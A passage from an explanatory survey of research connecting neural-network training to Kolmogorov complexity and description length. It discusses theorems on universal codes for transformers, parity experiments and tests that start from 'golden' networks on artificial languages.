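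In the first case, the negative result shows only that the draws have large S, so they are not the small networks of the theorem. A network with large weights can still compute a simple function, as ordinary Boolean networks with random weights often do. Musat leaves open whether looped networks with many random weights also favour short programs, what happens if the size of the network is random too, and whether the theorem extends to networks with limited time or memory.

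The largest gap is that the theorem describes the best solution but not how training would reach it. Musat lists several features of ordinary training, such as early stopping and noise, that earlier work has linked to small weights. Some evidence also suggests that training reduces visible complexity. In *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity*, Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) trained networks with two-valued weights on handwritten digits, 200 times for each of five sizes. Their complexity estimate, similar to the one Bakhtiarifard and colleagues used, followed the training loss more closely than entropy did. This result is much weaker than showing that training reaches the smallest description.

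### A description length for transformers

In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) approach the same gap from the opposite direction, asking whether a complexity penalty can match Kolmogorov complexity (K) and still suit gradient descent.

They call a two-part code universal if its smallest total, on any dataset, exceeds that of every other two-part code by at most a constant. The constant may depend on the two codes but not on the data. The smallest total of a universal code is, up to such a constant,

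min over f of [K(f) + log2(1/p(labels | inputs, f))].

A single transformer cannot achieve this, because it has a fixed number of layers and limited memory. The first main theorem is therefore about a series of ever larger transformers. Their weights can be given priors such that the smallest total approaches the universal one as the limits on time and memory grow, again up to a constant.

The proof builds a transformer that simulates a Turing machine. Extra tokens in front of the input hold the program, and the other weights interpret it. The prior gives a probability of 2^-L to the setting of the weights that holds a given L-bit program, and zero to any setting that doesn't hold a program. This prior has no slope, so gradient descent cannot use it.

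The second theorem gives a smoother version. As in Hinton and van Camp's method, each weight is a probability distribution over values, and the code for the weights is an adjustable mixture of Gaussians. Suppose the mixture for the tokens that hold the program has two equally likely narrow peaks at −1 and 1. A weight fixed at either value then takes exactly one bit to encode, while a weight in an unused position can stay spread over both peaks and takes no bits. An L-bit program therefore takes L bits plus a constant, however many unused positions there are. The layers also have to share their weights, or the code length would grow with the number of layers.

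The single fixed Gaussian prior implied by weight decay does worse in this analysis because it uses more than one bit to encode each bit of the program. Without shared layers and a way to leave out unused positions, the total number of bits grows with the size of the network even if the program stays short.

### Parity from two starting points

Shaw and colleagues then trained transformers to compute parity. They trained on 100,000 strings of 1 to 20 bits and tested on strings of 21 to 40 bits. They could compile a correct program directly into weights, so they knew one solution with a short description and could check whether training produced anything as good.

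| Starting weights | Training objective | Model, bits | Data, bits | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fit alone | not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Compiled program | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three networks got every training string right. The compiled solution is more than 3,000 times shorter than the one gradient descent reached from random weights, and it is the only one that computes parity on longer strings. The objective therefore ranks the right solution far above the wrong one, so the failure is in the search. Replacing Adam with plain SGD made the fit much worse and left accuracy on longer strings at chance.

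A smaller test gave a clue to the cause. A network with 16 hidden units had to copy four input bits to its output. A solution built by hand takes 99 bits in total to describe the weights and the data. Shaw and colleagues trained the network from random weights with several strengths of penalty on the weights' description length, and the best total was 337 bits. With the penalty at full strength, the weights took only 2.9 bits, but the data took 2,640, and accuracy was 54%. Training had stopped at a network that contained almost no information, the same problem Hinton and van Camp had with their peptides. In the solution built by hand, the weights sit in a few narrow peaks. In the trained networks, the mixture had merged into one broad peak, so every precise weight takes many bits to describe.

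These tasks are tiny, but the theorems matter most for large models and complex data, where the unknown constants are relatively small. The test shows that the trained solutions' descriptions are far from the shortest possible, but not that the compiled solution's description is the shortest.

Leaving out the weights also shortens the message. In a prequential code, the network predicts each label after training only on the earlier ones, and the receiver repeats the same training. Shaw and colleagues note that such codes have usually compressed better than those based on distributions over weights, but their length does not show how much of the code describes the model and how much describes the data. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the prequential regret, which can be calculated from the training run alone, is an upper limit on the trained network's complexity.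 Researchers can use it to measure how complex a network became, but not yet to steer training towards a simpler one.

### Starting from a perfect network

Starting training at the right answer and checking whether the network stays there tests an objective without relying on the search to find that answer. Abudy and colleagues did this with six small artificial languages, including the one with parentheses and brackets. For each language, they started from a "golden" network, whose predicted probabilities match the true ones.

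Abudy and colleagues encode a network by describing its units and connections and writing each weight as a fraction. The weight 1/10 has a short description, while 0.02234 has a longer one despite being smaller, because it equals 1,117/50,000. Description length has no usable gradient, so they used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the better ones.

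They compared the full description length with two standard penalties, L1 (the sum of the weights' absolute values) and L2 (the sum of their squares, as in weight decay). The table shows the percentage by which the loss on new strings exceeded the theoretical minimum when the search could change both weights and structure.

| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | Fit alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
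| Some a's, then as many b's | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| The same with a's, b's and c's | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Matched parentheses | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Matched parentheses and brackets | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested additions | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Toy English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

A slightly negative value is possible because the test strings are a finite sample of the language. Training for short description length gave the best result on every task. On the last two, it also cut the description of the golden network by more than half, from 967 to 431 bits and from 870 to 414.

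When the search could change only the weights, all the methods stayed within 1.3% of the minimum on the three simplest languages. On the other three, training for description length stayed within 0.8% of the minimum, while L2 was up to 39% above it.

The golden network was in the population from the start, so the experiment shows that the search keeps or simplifies a good solution, not that it can discover one. An earlier study by some of the same researchers failed to find a perfect network for parentheses and brackets because of the limits of its search. Each run also took up to two days on 252 processor cores, even though a few hundred bits can describe the networks.

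Abudy and colleagues then trained golden networks with gradient descent on three of the languages, using L1, L2 or no penalty. All of them moved away from the perfect solution. For matched parentheses, the loss on new strings started 0.8% above the minimum and rose to 1.0% with no penalty, 4.4% with L2 and 5.0% with L1. The description of the weights grew from 148 bits to at least about 4,900, because gradient descent replaced short fractions with long decimals.

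This seems to contradict Musat's theorem, in which L1 and L2 both lead to short programs. The difference is probably due to the precision of the weights. In his result, every nonzero weight adds substantially to the penalty, so the network with the smallest penalty has most weights at exactly zero. Gradient descent usually uses 32-bit numbers, so a weight can be small enough to add almost nothing to the penalty but still carry many bits. The theorem also applies to 32-bit weights, because they come from a finite set, but at that precision the terms it neglects may stay large until programs are far longer than any in these experiments.

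Abudy and colleagues also tried only one strength for each penalty in the gradient experiments. A weaker penalty might have harmed the predictions less, but it probably would not have kept the weights simple, since they became just as long to describe with no penalty.
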